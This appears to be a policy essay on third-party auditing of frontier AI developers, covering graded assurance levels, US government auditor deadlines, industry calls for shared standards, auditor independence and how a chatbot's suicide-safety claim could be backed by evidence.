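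The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage, wants audits to carry a label showing how thorough they were. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access. At level 4, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper treats level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

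Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company is hiding a serious fault. If a brief audit would find it 30% of the time and a deep audit 90% of the time, a clean brief audit lowers that chance to about 41%, while a clean deep audit lowers it to about 9%. Customers couldn't see that difference in an advertisement that said only "independently audited".

However, the level describes only how thorough the audit was. A company could pay for a level 3 audit, get a bad report and still advertise the level, so buyers would need to see both the level and the report.

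### The White House's two deadlines

Auditing is now a voluntary, government-backed commitment in the United States. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

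Oddly, the auditors will arrive a month before the standards. They can use the time to learn how each company works, but any opinion they give in January will rest on criteria that they or the companies choose. Under minimum standards, a buyer also learns only which companies passed. If all six pass, which seems likely since they volunteered, buyers will be able to use the result to rule out careless suppliers but not to rank the six.

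Buyers could compare the companies if auditors published a little more information, which would fit in a public table with six columns. Auditors would have to answer the same questions about each company over the same months and name the models they examined, including those that only staff can use. Each report would also need to list the failures as well as the overall verdict, describe what the company had removed from the report, and state who chose and paid the auditor.

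The government's record on disclosure isn't encouraging. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to hand over key documents about a separate voluntary testing scheme, after reaching an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. Secret tests may help officials spot dangerous models, but customers can't use them to judge a company's advertising.

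Voluntary schemes also let companies pick their examiners, as Anthropic did in September when it kept its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Companies call for common standards

The leading developers say they want shared rules. *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, called for such standards in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

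Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane compared this to cooperation among airlines and said the three companies didn't need an exemption from competition law. Two senators had proposed a narrow exemption anyway, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. Lehane also said OpenAI would support bipartisan bills in Congress on catastrophic risks.

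Cooperation of this kind could make every company safer without making any safety claim easier to check. Companies that warn each other about a dangerous flaw don't have to tell customers which of them had it first. The proposed exemption also leaves out most of what families are suing OpenAI over, such as how a chatbot responds to a teenager in distress. If the three largest developers designed a common benchmark, they could choose tests on which they all did well. For the scores to be much use to buyers, an outside body would have to write the tests.

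### Who gains and who pays

Large developers calling for standards may expect the standards to hurt smaller competitors. If meeting the standards took a team like Apollo Research's at OpenAI, with six people working for four months, it would cost $1 million at an assumed $500,000 per person per year. That would be a minor expense for Anthropic but a tenth of annual revenue for a start-up bringing in $10 million.

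Governments can limit this burden by requiring deep audits only of companies that train the most powerful models, the same limit that the state laws on incident reporting already use. A small firm that builds a product on somebody else's model could be asked only for a common benchmark and a short report. It may gain more from a trusted grade than the incumbents do, because it has no reputation to advertise. But a threshold based on computing power would exempt some small companies whose chatbots talk to vulnerable people, so the benchmark shouldn't be optional for them.

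The worry that disclosure helps attackers is strongest for tests about weapons, because a sample question about making a virus more dangerous could itself be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company leave out such details, show them to an independent body, and print that body's statement in the report. This is workable for real security risks, but the stated purpose of Anthropic's redactions of METR's report was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic might reply that speeding up competitors is a safety risk too. An evaluator could make such redactions easier to judge by stating the reason for each one.

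Making auditors independent of the companies they audit is harder. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides whether to grant any extra access they request.

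Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that standard full of loopholes. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also can't deal with evaluators who go easy on a company because they hope to be invited back. Everyone in this small field has that incentive, however honest they are, and disclosure forms will not remove it.

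Changing who hires the auditors might make safety claims comparable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, auditors for some factories were assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and had their readings spot-checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

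An auditor's judgement about an AI model's hidden tendencies is harder to repeat than a pollution reading. There are also too few qualified evaluators to assign them at random. But six companies could pay into a common fund now, and someone independent of them could assign the evaluators.

### One claim with its evidence

A developer might advertise that its chatbot gives harmful answers half as often as a competitor's when people mention suicide. If all of these reforms were in place, a buyer could look up the evidence for that claim.

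| Reform | Evidence that would come with the claim |
|---|---|
| Reporting standard | Product versions and dates; number of conversations and failures; a sample conversation; safeguards in use; the judge's error rate on each product |
| Common benchmark | Scores from an outside body that wrote long conversations, kept them secret and ran them on both products |
| Examiners inside both companies | The share of real conversations about suicide that went badly, using one detection system and one definition of harm |
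| Graded audit | The depth of the audit, and confirmation that customers get the same version that the testers got |
| Government rules | Reports from both companies in the same form, with the reasons for any redactions and the source of the auditor's fee |

The test would have to be large, since 1,000 requests per model were too few to support "half as often" in the earlier advertising example. If each product were tested on 10,000 conversations and the failure rates were 2% and 4%, the true ratio would plausibly lie between 0.42 and 0.59, assuming the results are independent and the judge is accurate. "About half as often" would then fairly describe the test results.

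The developer could run the benchmark without its rival's help, because anyone can buy access to a released chatbot. To compare figures from real conversations, the rival would have to give the examiners access. If it refused, the advertisement could report only the test results: "In 10,000 simulated conversations about suicide in March, an independent laboratory judged 2% of our chatbot's answers harmful and 4% of theirs."
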